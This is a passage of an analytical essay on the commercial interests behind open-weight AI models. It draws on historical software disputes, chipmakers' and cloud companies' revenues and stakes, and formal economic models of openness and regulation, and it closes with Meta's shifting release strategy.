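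The security argument came up in May 2002, in the final stage of the American antitrust case against Microsoft. The company had settled with the federal government, but nine states and the District of Columbia wanted harsher terms. They asked the court to make Microsoft reveal much more about how Windows worked and release Internet Explorer's source code, as InternetNews' *Microsoft Back in Court* reported. Gates objected that rivals could then copy Windows and Office without paying for the research, according to InternetNews' *Gates Claims Remedies Would Cripple Microsoft*.

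Allchin instead argued that disclosure would endanger the country. He told the court that armed forces in Afghanistan used computers running Windows, so hackers' attacks on networks affected national security. According to Carlson (2002), in *Allchin*, he then conceded that one of the protocols in Message Queuing, a part of Windows that passes data between programs, contained a coding mistake. He said attackers could exploit it if Microsoft described the protocol before repairing it.

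The states' lawyer asked how much Microsoft needed to keep secret. Allchin could name one protocol and two programming interfaces, plus an unknown number that dealt with piracy and copyright protection. He did not expect the list of protocols to be long, according to CRN's *Allchin Takes the Stand*. Computerworld reported that another Microsoft executive had testified that the company would only have to withhold cryptographic keys and their locations, but Allchin disagreed. The federal settlement already allowed Microsoft to withhold information that would compromise security.

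Allchin was right that publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but this justified keeping one protocol secret only until Microsoft had fixed it. It did not justify never letting outsiders see how Windows worked. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in eWeek's *Allchin Raises the Bar in Arrogance*, argued that designers should publish their work because others would otherwise break it in secret. However, publication does not guarantee that anyone examines the work. Programmers overlooked Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the free encryption library OpenSSL, for two years until 2014.

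The court never tested the claim by ordering full disclosure. In November 2002 the judge approved most of the federal settlement and rejected most of what the states had asked for. Microsoft's own conduct then undercut the broad version of Allchin's argument:

- By February 2003 Microsoft had a programme that let governments inspect Windows source code, and Britain, Russia and NATO had joined. This was supervised access for selected customers, but Microsoft evidently thought it could manage the risk of showing its code to a foreign military power.
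- In February 2004 someone leaked part of the code for two older versions of Windows. Within days a programmer had used it to find a flaw in Internet Explorer, which gives Allchin some support, but no wave of attacks followed.
- In January 2006, under pressure from European regulators, Microsoft (2006) offered to license source code for parts of its server software. Its general counsel, Brad Smith, made clear that "We are not open sourcing Windows", as Tech Monitor reported, and said that the company did not want open-source developers publishing its specifications.
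- In 2008 it put thousands of pages of protocol descriptions on its website, free to read. They now include the Message Queuing protocols.

Microsoft's opinion of open source changed along with its business. Its cloud service rents out machines that can run Linux as easily as Windows, so Microsoft makes money from Linux too. In 2014 Satya Nadella, Ballmer's successor, said that Microsoft loved Linux, and in 2018 the company paid $7.5 billion for GitHub, the main site where programmers share open-source code.

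### The fight over file formats in Massachusetts

In September 2005 the government of Massachusetts decided that its agencies should save documents in open formats starting in January 2007. The approved formats included OpenDocument, which grew out of OpenOffice's file format, but not Microsoft's formats. State officials wanted to be able to read public records decades later without depending on one supplier. Sun and IBM, which both sold or gave away software that used OpenDocument, supported the policy.

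Microsoft did not support OpenDocument in Office, so the policy threatened its sales to the state. Microsoft argued that the policy would be expensive and would unfairly favour one format. Advocates for disabled workers objected because screen readers and similar tools worked much better with Office than with its free rivals. The advocates had no stake in Microsoft's sales, and the state had to take their objection seriously.

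Peter Quinn, who ran the state's technology, resigned a few months later. A newspaper had questioned his trips to conferences, and although a state review cleared him, he said the controversy had become a distraction. Microsoft meanwhile submitted its own new format to a standards body, and in August 2007 Massachusetts added that format to its approved list, so agencies could keep using Office. Microsoft added OpenDocument support to Office in 2009, which gave the policy's supporters part of what they wanted.

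### Companies that closed their code again

Some companies publish code and then find that others earn money from it. MongoDB published a popular database and sold its own hosted version, but cloud companies could run the same database for their customers without paying MongoDB. In October 2018 MongoDB adopted a new licence that requires anyone selling the database as a service to publish the code of the entire service, which no large cloud company was likely to do. The Open Source Initiative has not approved the licence. Amazon responded in January 2019 with its own database that worked with programs written for MongoDB.

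Elastic, which makes the search program Elasticsearch, made a similar change in early 2021 and named Amazon as the reason. Amazon took the last version under the old licence and continued it as OpenSearch. Elastic could not change the terms of versions it had already released, just as a developer cannot withdraw weights that people already have. In August 2024 Elastic brought back an open-source licence as an option.

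Both companies argued that the cloud companies were taking value without giving enough back. They also had a financial interest, since each sold a hosted service that competed with Amazon's. The licence change did not obviously harm either company. Elastic's revenue grew from $608 million in the year to April 2021 to about $1.5 billion four years later, though demand for cloud software was also growing quickly. Moonshot addressed the same problem in advance with its licence for Kimi K3, which calls for large hosts to make a separate agreement.

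### Where the comparison with model weights holds

The commercial reasoning applies well to open-weight models. MongoDB and Elastic closed their code when other companies profited from it, and Meta later stopped publishing its strongest models. The software companies' public arguments matched their commercial interests, but a self-interested argument could still be partly right, as Allchin's was about the unrepaired protocol.

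The comparison is weaker on safety. Describing the protocol Allchin worried about was no longer dangerous once Microsoft had repaired it and customers had installed the repair. Some customers install repairs late, and the WannaCry attack of 2017 spread through computers that had missed an update Microsoft had issued two months earlier. But the owner of a vulnerable computer wants the repair, while someone using an open-weight model to plan an attack will keep the old version rather than switch to one that refuses to help.

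Outsiders can read source code, find a mistake and correct it. They can also study a model's weights, but nobody can yet reliably find or remove a dangerous ability by inspecting billions of numbers. The old argument that publication makes a product safer because more people inspect it therefore applies less well to weights. Researchers can still learn a good deal by testing an open-weight model in ways that a closed model's owner would not allow.

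Open-weight models also differ from free software in what it costs to replace them. Thousands of programmers can improve Linux a little at a time, and after Oracle took over OpenOffice, volunteers continued it as LibreOffice in 2010. Volunteers can fine-tune a published model, but they cannot build its successor this way because training a leading model from scratch can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The supply of strong open-weight models therefore depends on a few sponsors and their commercial interests. A costly testing rule that discouraged those sponsors could end the supply, whereas Linux could have survived the loss of any one sponsor.

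Office suites and browsers are also poor guides to the misuse of open-weight models, because a criminal gains little from a free word processor. Encryption is a closer comparison. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of strong encryption, fearing that criminals and foreign states would use it to hide their messages. Netscape had to offer foreign customers a version of its browser with weaker encryption. American software companies lobbied against the rule, arguing that it cost them sales and that foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere. The government relaxed the controls in January 2000, including those on published source code.

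The companies had an obvious stake, but they were right that encryption was already available abroad, and online shopping and banking came to depend on it. The police were also right that criminals would use it. But encryption helps criminals hide what they can already do, while a sufficiently capable model could teach them to do something new, such as making a biological weapon. The good outcome with encryption is therefore weak evidence that publishing the weights of such a model would be safe.

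## Chipmakers, cloud companies and hosts

By September 2026 Nvidia had put more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face, by its own count more than any other contributor. Its income comes from chips, and in the three months to 25 October 2026 it took in $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8%.

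### How a free model becomes chip sales

An insurer that wants a model to read damage claims can download one of Nvidia's Nemotron models for free and rent Nvidia machines from a cloud company to fine-tune it on old claims. Running the fine-tuned model on every new claim then takes far more computing over the years than the fine-tuning did. As the cloud company's machines fill up, it orders more from Nvidia. If only expensive closed models were available, the insurer might not use any computing at all.

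The insurer's programmers will probably also write their tools with CUDA, the software Nvidia has supplied for its chips since 2006. Moving those tools to another company's chips takes work, so their next project is likely to run on Nvidia chips too. But Nvidia tells investors that open-source AI could reduce demand for its products if developers run it on competitors' machines.

Nvidia publishes training data and code along with many of its weights. In Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, Lambert explains this as an attempt to help many companies build their own models. Each would need chips, and no lab could become the only seller of AI. Lambert isn't sure the plan will work, because training keeps getting more expensive and fewer developers want to do all of it themselves.

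Bryan Catanzaro, one of three vice-presidents who lead Nemotron, gave two reasons for the project in a January 2026 interview, Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*. First, Nvidia has to understand how the newest models work to design chips for them, and customers such as Meta limit what they tell Nvidia to protect knowledge they gained at great expense. Second, Nvidia gains customers when more people build with AI. Catanzaro called the project "a business decision" and not charity. Only the second reason explains why Nvidia publishes the models, since it could learn how to design chips from models it kept secret.

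Nvidia may spend well below the reported $26 billion on open-weight models. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported in early 2026 that the company would spend that amount over five years, citing a company filing and executives' interviews with *Wired*. According to *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, however, the figure in the filing is for cloud-computing contracts. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief and now its interim chief executive, said in August that such contracts support many kinds of research, from chip design to open models, as Jon Peddie Research reported.

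Even the full sum would be small for Nvidia. Spread over five years, it comes to $5.2 billion a year. At a gross margin of 74.8%, Nvidia would cover that with about $7 billion of extra sales a year, or 1.5% of its annual sales at the autumn 2026 rate.

### The risk that Nvidia reported to investors

Nvidia told shareholders in its *Annual Review* (2026) that any rule limiting its support for applications built on Chinese models, such as DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi, could have a "material impact" on its business. It added that the US government was considering such limits and that they would favour foreign competitors. Nvidia first listed this risk in May 2025, according to The Standard's *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump*.

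Companies list many risks in these reports, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Nvidia does not estimate how much it would lose. Still, the warning shows that Nvidia had considered its own sales before it led the 2026 campaign. Nvidia has not avoided the risk, and by August 2026 it had extended its hardware and software support for DeepSeek and Qwen, according to OECD's *Nvidia Expands Support for Chinese AI Models Amid U.S. Regulatory Risks* (2026).

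American export rules have almost completely shut Nvidia out of China's market for data-centre chips, but Nvidia can still sell chips to run Chinese models on servers in the US or Europe.

### Why small buyers matter to Nvidia

Nvidia's biggest customers are also becoming its competitors. The largest cloud and internet companies (hyperscalers) bought $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre sales in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design their own AI chips. Anthropic runs Claude partly on Google's and Amazon's chips, and OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom. Nvidia warns in its annual report that customers may develop their own solutions and can generally cancel orders with little notice and no penalty.

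Hospitals, mid-sized banks and national research institutes cannot design chips, so Nvidia is less likely to lose their business and can probably bargain with them from a stronger position. Open-weight models give these buyers something to run on their machines, so Nvidia can sell to them directly or through small cloud companies.

Sales outside the hyperscalers reached $47.5 billion in the October quarter, almost triple the figure a year earlier, while sales to hyperscalers rose by about 70%. In the year to January 2026, sales to governments and national AI projects more than tripled to over $30 billion. These figures do not measure the use of open models. Customers outside the hyperscalers include cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which rent many of their machines to closed developers.

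Smaller customers also have weaker finances, the investor Tunguz points out, so Nvidia will probably have to lend to more of them. In one quarter of 2026, customers' average payment time rose from 45 days to 60. Kress attributed the increase to long payment terms for large customers with good credit ratings, which suggests that small buyers did not cause it.

Nvidia also has money at stake in closed developers. It agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and it has promised up to $105 billion of credit support tied to a data-centre campus for OpenAI in Ohio, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings*. A collapse in closed developers' income would hurt Nvidia both as a supplier and as an investor. This exposure weakens its interest in free models but probably does not reverse it. In the pricing example, the chip seller opposed a ban on open models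 even when it owned half of the closed developer.

### Cloud companies with a partner to protect

A cloud company that rents out machines earns the same whatever model its customer runs. When it sells ready-made access to a closed model, it shares the revenue with the developer. It usually pays the developer nothing for an open-weight model, but any other host can offer the same model, so competition holds down the price.

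Microsoft, Amazon and Google do all of these things. They also own stakes in the closed developers, sell their own models and make chips.

| Company | Investment in closed developers | Own models | Own AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI after its October 2025 restructuring; up to $5 billion pledged to Anthropic | MAI (closed), Phi (open-weight) | Maia |
| Amazon | $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and up to $25 billion more pledged in April 2026; up to $50 billion pledged to OpenAI | Nova (closed) | Trainium |
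| Google | About 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, and up to $40 billion more pledged in April 2026 | Gemini (closed), Gemma (open-weight) | TPU |

The closed developers are also large customers of the companies that own shares in them. In 2025, OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The same year, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, a deal listed in Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. If free models took sales from OpenAI, Microsoft's shares in OpenAI would lose value, and OpenAI might struggle to pay for the computing it has ordered.

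The pricing example gives a rough idea of when a stake like this outweighs the cloud business. A cloud company that adds a margin m to each unit of computing loses m(100 − m)/6 when a ban on open models cuts its sales. The closed developer earns ((100 − m)/3)² under the ban, and the cloud company receives a share s of that. The gain and loss are equal when s = 1.5m/(100 − m). If s is 27%, the size of Microsoft's holding in OpenAI, they are equal when m is about 15, roughly a quarter of what customers pay for computing in the example when models are free. With a smaller margin, the cloud company gains from a ban.

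Real cloud companies are close enough to this line that their shareholdings alone do not determine their stance. Amazon's cloud division has kept about a third of its revenue as operating profit in recent years, but the margin on renting out AI chips is probably lower. The example also assumes one closed developer and one cloud company. In practice, Microsoft would share the benefit of a ban with Anthropic, Google and every other seller of closed models, so it would gain less than the formula implies.

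Microsoft has another reason to want cheap models, since models are an expense in the AI features it sells in Office and other applications. When a customer moves an open-weight model onto Amazon's Trainium chips, Amazon earns the chipmaker's margin as well as the cloud company's. Of the three, Google has the most obvious interest in restriction because it owns all of Gemini and part of Anthropic. But it also earns money from cloud rental and from advertising, which benefits when people use more of the web.

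The theory therefore predicts only a weak or divided interest for these three companies. All three supported the July 2026 letter. Amazon and Nvidia's competitor AMD appear in the longer list of signatories that Microsoft (2026) published in August.

### Hosts and the model library

Specialised hosts such as Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten have a much clearer interest in open-weight models, because closed developers do not give them weights to run. Nvidia's CFO, Kress, told investors in August that Together AI was taking in more than $1 billion a year at its current rate (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). Nvidia has said that such hosts cut their customers' costs by up to ten times by running open models on its Blackwell chips, though this is a best-case figure from the chips' supplier.

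Many of the models that hosts offer are Chinese. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* reported that in July 2026 Chinese open-weight models took more than 60% of the tokens that American companies sent through OpenRouter, up from under 10% at the start of 2025. Nine of the ten most used models were Chinese, and Nvidia made the other. Foundation Capital is an investment firm arguing against a ban. The share across all American companies is surely lower, because OpenRouter's customers are people who like to compare models. But a ban on using Chinese models would remove most of what a host sells if its customers resemble OpenRouter's.

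CoreWeave is less exposed to the loss of open-weight models. It rents out many machines under long contracts, and its biggest customers have included Microsoft and OpenAI, so it would keep much of its business without those models. It is also close to Nvidia, which invested a further $2 billion in it in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026). Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* describes CoreWeave as a friendly sales channel for Nvidia against Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Nvidia has also agreed to use capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion.

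Hugging Face earns little from each model it stores, but its whole business depends on people publishing them. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts Nvidia's $12.93 billion offer at about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue. That implies revenue of about $150 million, so Nvidia is clearly paying for something other than current sales. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until autumn 2026, promised that the site would stay open to every model, cloud and chip, and that nobody would need Nvidia machines to use it.

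Buying Hugging Face gives Nvidia a second reason to oppose restrictions, but it may also give Nvidia power over other companies that depend on open models. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI and use it to hurt competitors (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. If Nvidia favoured its own chips on the site, cloud companies that sell computing on Trainium or TPU chips would benefit less from open models than they do today.

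### Do free models reduce investment in chips?

Some of Nvidia's largest customers could lose business to open-weight models. In its annual report, Nvidia estimates that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful part of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words. If open-weight models cut OpenAI's income, it may buy less computing, and Nvidia could lose more from that than it gains from insurers and hospitals.

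Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan and now leads OpenAI's strategic futures team, makes a broader version of this argument. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports his July 2026 claim that open-weight models "deter further AI capex", meaning capital spending on things like data centres. Ball accepts that open models spread existing abilities about as quickly as closed ones. But he worries that if a free model soon matches every expensive new one, nobody will be able to recover the cost of training the next generation, and investors will stop funding it. He thinks governments might eventually be the only funders left for the most advanced models.

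OpenAI gains if people accept this argument and Nvidia gains if they reject it, so neither company's interest shows whether it is right. Neil Chilson, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that progress also includes putting AI to use, which open models speed up. His point about the value of open models is fair, but it doesn't show whether investment in new ones would fall.

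Chip demand comes from both training new models and running existing ones. Ball's argument concerns training, while Nvidia's rests mainly on running models, which the company says has now overtaken training as the larger source of demand. Closed developers spend much of their income on computing for their next models, so part of their profit margin goes to chipmakers. Free models can therefore reduce training by closed developers while increasing the use of models everywhere else.

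How much use must grow for chipmakers to gain depends on why the free model is cheaper. A company might pay a closed developer $10 to process a batch of documents, of which $4 covers computing. A free model of the same size might cost $5 on a hosting service, also including $4 for computing, so every additional batch adds to chip demand. But if the free model needs only $2 of computing per batch, customers must process more than twice as many batches before chipmakers gain. The economist William Stanley Jevons similarly argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

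The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 tested both possibilities, since the model was free and seemed to need unusually little computing. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion. A month later Huang praised R1 to analysts and told them it would not reduce demand, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia's sales have risen in every quarter since.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue (billions) |
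|---|---|
| January 2025 | $39.3 |
| April 2025 | $44.1 |
| July 2025 | $46.7 |
| October 2025 | $57.0 |
| January 2026 | $68.1 |
| April 2026 | $81.6 |
| July 2026 | $96.2 |
| October 2026 | $115.8 |

Growth was slowest in mid-2025, after the American government restricted sales of one of Nvidia's chips to China. The investors who sold in January 2025 were therefore wrong about the next two years. But rising orders from closed developers account for part of the growth.

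Investment has not yet fallen as Ball expects. Kress said that venture capital funding for AI exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025, and that companies spend roughly 70% of it on computing. Those six months ended before Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came much closer to the leading closed models and alarmed investors (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). In the quarter after K3, Nvidia raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion. But its customers had probably planned much of their spending before K3, so a loss of confidence could take longer to appear.

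The main question is whether a closed developer keeps its lead long enough to recover its training costs. In a June 2026 passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball wrote that laboratories have only a few months after a release to earn good margins before competition arrives, and that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved companies. The second remark was about limits on access to the most advanced models, but it also supports Nvidia's argument that investment in computing depends on wide use.

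Other companies could also pay for some of the training. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) argues that chip sellers are good long-term funders of open models because they profit from whatever people run. Lambert doubts that this will be enough, because for open models to keep pace, their sponsors' returns would have to grow in proportion to Anthropic's and OpenAI's API profits. He thinks open models will most likely do specialised work for many companies while closed models keep the most valuable markets. In that case Nvidia would still gain from open models, and closed developers would still have reason to buy its chips.

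### What each type of firm should want

The table shows the position each firm's commercial interest implies on the five kinds of restriction. The firms' public statements may differ.

| Type of firm | Ban on release | Ban on using foreign models | Testing before release | Liability or shutdown duties | Limits on distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Oppose strongly | Oppose | Accept if cheap, oppose if slow | Oppose | Oppose mildly |
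| Cloud company without a large stake in a closed developer (CoreWeave) | Oppose mildly | Oppose mildly | Little stake | Oppose if they apply to owners of machines | Little stake |
| Cloud company with a closed partner (Microsoft, Amazon, Google) | Divided | Divided | Accept if it covers all models | Divided | Support |
| Specialised host (Together AI, Fireworks AI) | Oppose strongly | Oppose strongly | Accept if cheap, oppose if slow | Oppose strongly | Oppose |
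| Model library (Hugging Face) | Oppose strongly | Oppose strongly | Accept if developers do the testing | Oppose strongly | Oppose mildly |

A ban on using foreign models would bring users to Nvidia's own Nemotron models, which are among the few American alternatives that companies already use widely. But Nvidia would lose chip sales wherever customers could not find a good replacement for Qwen or Kimi and gave up the work. It earns far more from chips than from models, so it should still oppose the ban, as its warning to investors implies.

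Liability rules matter most to hosts and libraries because the duty might fall on them. If a court could hold Hugging Face responsible for harm done with any of the three million models it hosts, the site would have to examine each one or delete most of them. A duty that applied only to the original developer would cost the site much less, though it could still lose models if their developers stopped publishing. The big cloud companies already employ large legal and security teams, so a duty to check customers would cost them less per customer than it would cost Together AI, and might even bring them business.

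Compulsory testing divides these companies less than a ban would, because its cost does not rise with use. Hosts would lose more from delay. Their customers want new models quickly, and a closed developer could release a competing model in the meantime if its test were easier to pass. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues more generally that rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed ones.

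Cloud companies and the hosts they compete with could disagree about limits on distillation. Microsoft, Amazon and Google own shares in the developers whose outputs others copy, and all three sell closed models. Hosts would have weaker models to offer if Moonshot and similar developers could no longer train on outputs from Claude or GPT. The limits would affect Nvidia only indirectly, by reducing the use of open models, and Nvidia already has one of the few large open-model programmes that a sponsor can fund from other income.

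## Model makers that lead, lag and change course

Lerner and Tirole's condition for releasing code also applies to model weights. A developer that publishes its weights gives up part of its access profit, what it earns by selling use of the model. Publishing pays only if the developer gains more than it gives up, through wider use, weaker rivals or sales of something else. The lag rule is that a lagging developer, one whose best model is clearly behind the strongest on sale, is the most likely to publish, because it has few paying customers to lose.

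### One company before and after catching up

A hypothetical company runs social apps with advertising and also sells access to its AI model. The table shows its annual profit in millions of dollars.

| | Behind, publishes its best model | Caught up, publishes its best model | Caught up, publishes an older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access profit without the release | 200 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Access profit after the release | 50 | 800 | 2,700 |
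| Access profit lost | 150 | 2,200 | 300 |
| Gain elsewhere in the business | 500 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Net effect of publishing | +350 | −1,200 | +300 |

While the company is behind, few customers pay for its model, so it gives up only 150 in access profit by publishing. It gains 500 elsewhere, because outside programmers make the model cheaper to run in its apps and the leading developers have less profit to spend on competing apps. After it catches up, the gain from publishing its best model doubles, but the lost access profit grows almost fifteenfold, so the company keeps that model closed. It can still profit from publishing an older model, since most paying customers want the best one.

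The company's stake in a restriction changes too. A ban on all releases would cost it 350 a year while it is behind and 300 after it has caught up. A ban that covered only models as good as its best would cost the company nothing once it had caught up, and would protect the 3,000 from any rival that wanted to publish an equal model. Compulsory testing that cost 400 a year would make both profitable releases unprofitable.

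If a rival publishes an equally good model first, the company's access profit falls to about 800 whatever it does. Publishing its own best model then reduces that profit only a little further, so one release can lead to several. Because the rule depends on access profit rather than quality, a developer that sells no access has no access profit to lose by publishing, even if its model is the best in the world.

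### Two developers with equally good models

The lag rule gives little guidance on developers whose models are about equally good. The November 2026 version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* analyzes that case in a market with two periods. In the first, one developer, the incumbent, is the only supplier. A second company, the deployer, pays for the incumbent's model and adapts it into a product, such as an assistant for an online shop. In the second period, another developer, the entrant, offers an equally capable model at a low fee, and the deployer chooses between them.

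The incumbent first sets a fee per use, w, and a level of openness, η. Openness includes downloadable weights, as well as documentation, tools and licence terms that make a model easier to adapt. The deployer then chooses the quality of its product, Q, and adapting the model to reach that quality costs it Q²/(1 + η). Customers use the product Q times, and each use brings the deployer r in revenue. The deployer earns most when Q = (1 + η)(r − w)/2, so it builds a better product when the model is more open or the fee is lower.

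By the second period, the deployer's experience with the incumbent's model divides the cost of adapting it again by 1 + kQ, where k measures how much the deployer learns from each use. The incumbent's openness also helps the entrant, because the deployer can reuse the published tools and settings with the entrant's model, which divides the cost of adapting that model by 1 + η. Both developers are fully open in the second period, since there is no third, and both charge the low fee. The deployer therefore stays with the incumbent only if kQ is at least as large as η, that is, if its experience reduces the cost of adaptation at least as much as the published tools and settings do.

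The incumbent then has three strategies worth considering:

- Harvest: it charges the high fee and opens its model fully, then loses the deployer in the second period.
- Defend: it keeps the high fee but limits its openness just enough to stop the deployer from leaving.
- Dominate: it charges the low fee, so the deployer uses the model much more and learns more about it. The incumbent can then be fairly open without losing the deployer.

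The paper's main illustration sets r at 5, the two fees at 2.5 and 0.5, and the maximum openness at 1.5. With these values, the best strategy changes with k as follows.

| Strategy | Range of k | First-period fee | First-period openness | Supplier in second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Up to 0.19 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Entrant |
| Defend | 0.19 to 0.24 | 2.5 | 0.32, rising to 0.42 | Incumbent |
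| Dominate | 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.5 | 1.14, rising towards 1.5 | Incumbent |

If k is 0.2, the deployer uses the model 3.13 times under Harvest and the incumbent earns 7.81, all in the first period. Under Defend, the incumbent cuts its openness to 0.33, which reduces first-period use to 1.67. It earns only 4.17 in that period, but it keeps the deployer and earns another 3.75 in the second, for a total of 7.92. If k is 0.25, Dominate is better still and brings in 9.0.

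Openness therefore falls and then rises as learning becomes stronger. When k is small, the incumbent would have to restrict its model severely to keep the deployer, and the future income wouldn't justify that. When k is large, the deployer's own experience keeps it loyal, so the incumbent can publish more. The table compares markets with different values of k, so it does not predict that a single developer will open, close and reopen its model over time.

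A law that requires full openness can backfire in this market, an effect the paper calls an openness trap. The incumbent can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to charge the low fee and switches to Harvest. If k is 0.26, the law raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5 and cuts first-period use from 5.42 to 3.13. Second-period use rises from 13.55 to 14.06 because the entrant's model is now easier to adapt, but the total benefit to the developers, the deployer and the users falls from 158.7 to 154.2, or about 3%.

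In this illustration, the trap is limited to values of k between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the analysis covers. Only there does the law do harm. It changes nothing under Harvest and helps under Defend. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience also carries over to the entrant's model. Vercel's customers moved about half of their traffic to open-weight models within eight months, which suggests that much of their experience carried over.

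Subsidies can also backfire. If a government pays the deployer 0.5 for each use, the extra use may make a high fee more attractive to the incumbent. For some values of k, the incumbent then moves from Dominate to Defend and makes its model less open. If its fee is 0.8 under Dominate and 2.5 under Defend, the deployer's payment rises from 0.8 to 2.0 even after the subsidy.

The analysis assumes that a fully open developer can still collect a high fee, which partly fits Alibaba's paid Qwen service. But once the weights are public, other hosts can offer the same model for less, so a developer would struggle to charge the Harvest fee without a restrictive licence. The result is more secure for a developer that owns its deployer. In the paper, such a company opens its model fully because it has no outside customer to lose. Meta came close to this when it used Llama mainly in its own apps.

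### A legal definition of "open"

Some laws treat open models more leniently, so developers have a reason to meet the legal definition of "open". In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) studied how such a definition affects what developers release. In their analysis, a developer builds a general-purpose model and a specialist fine-tunes it for one field. The two bargain over how to share the revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make the model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

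The regulator sets an openness threshold T and a penalty p. A model that scores T or more counts as open, and the developer of a less open model incurs p. The penalty can represent a fine or paperwork that open models are exempt from. Openness reduces the developer's share of the revenue and requires more spending on documentation and safety work, but it also lowers hosting costs and improves the developer's reputation.

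If fine-tuning adds little to the model, the developer opens it only when the penalty p is greater than T × q × (1 + δ − ε − c). T is the threshold, q is the quality of the model, δ is the share of revenue the developer would get if it stayed closed, ε is the gain in reputation and c is the cost of running the model. Suppose T is 0.5, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.15 and c is 0.01. The developer then opens a model of quality 0.5 only if the penalty is above about 0.34, and a model of quality 5 only if it is above about 3.35. A regulator therefore needs a larger penalty to get a better model opened, which is the lag rule again.

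A developer can respond to the rule in several ways:

- It complies if the penalty is high enough. It then opens its model exactly as far as the threshold requires and no further.
- It stays closed and pays if the penalty is too low. The regulator gets no extra openness, and Qiu and colleagues warn that developers of strong models may treat the payment as a business expense.
- It withdraws the model if both the threshold and the penalty are too high, which is the worst outcome for everybody.

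For weak models, a moderate rule can leave both companies better off. The threat of a penalty leads the specialist to accept a smaller share of the revenue, so the developer gains by opening a model it would otherwise have kept closed, and the specialist improves it. For strong models, the rule can only transfer money from the developer to the specialist.

Qiu and colleagues compared these results with real releases. Better-performing models had a higher share of closed components, and developers such as Google published weaker models alongside stronger closed ones. This fits the theory but doesn't show the developers' motives, since a company worried about misuse would also hold back its strongest model. The theory also leaves out competition between developers and any harm from misuse, so a regulator cannot use it to decide how much openness is desirable.

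Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act exempts free and open models from some documentation duties, but not models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act therefore gives developers little reason to open their strongest models, which they would lose most by publishing. A developer that follows these incentives publishes a weaker model and keeps its best one closed. Constantin (2026) observed this pattern at Meta in October 2026, in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*.

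### Meta changes course twice

Meta began publishing its Llama models in 2023. In July 2024 it released a version that came close to the best closed models of the time, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay in favour of open-source AI. According to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*, he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system that could restrict what it built. Although Meta was barely behind by then, publishing Llama did not reduce its revenue because, as Zuckerberg also pointed out, it did not sell access to models.

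Zuckerberg also argued in the essay that open models were safer. He wrote that open-source software had been more secure because more people examined it, and that governments and large companies could use their greater computing power to stop criminals who had the same models. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, replied in Time that not all large actors are benevolent and that authoritarian states could use models like Llama too. But Zuckerberg also said on a podcast that year that publishing models might stop being safe if AI's abilities changed significantly (Fortune, 2025).

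Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, disappointed developers. In a September 2026 interview, reported in Chinese by 龙 in *扎克伯格谈Muse*, Zuckerberg called the aftermath "the scariest moment" and said he had wrongly believed that the company was on track. He blamed himself for having hundreds of people work in parallel when training a language model needs a small, close team. Meta hired new researchers and began to favour models that it could keep private and charge for (Griffin and Wagner, 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*).

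Zuckerberg's public view of safety changed during the same months. At the end of July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta's business plan had also changed, and it now hoped to sell access to its models. Those models had just fallen behind, so they had not suddenly become dangerous.

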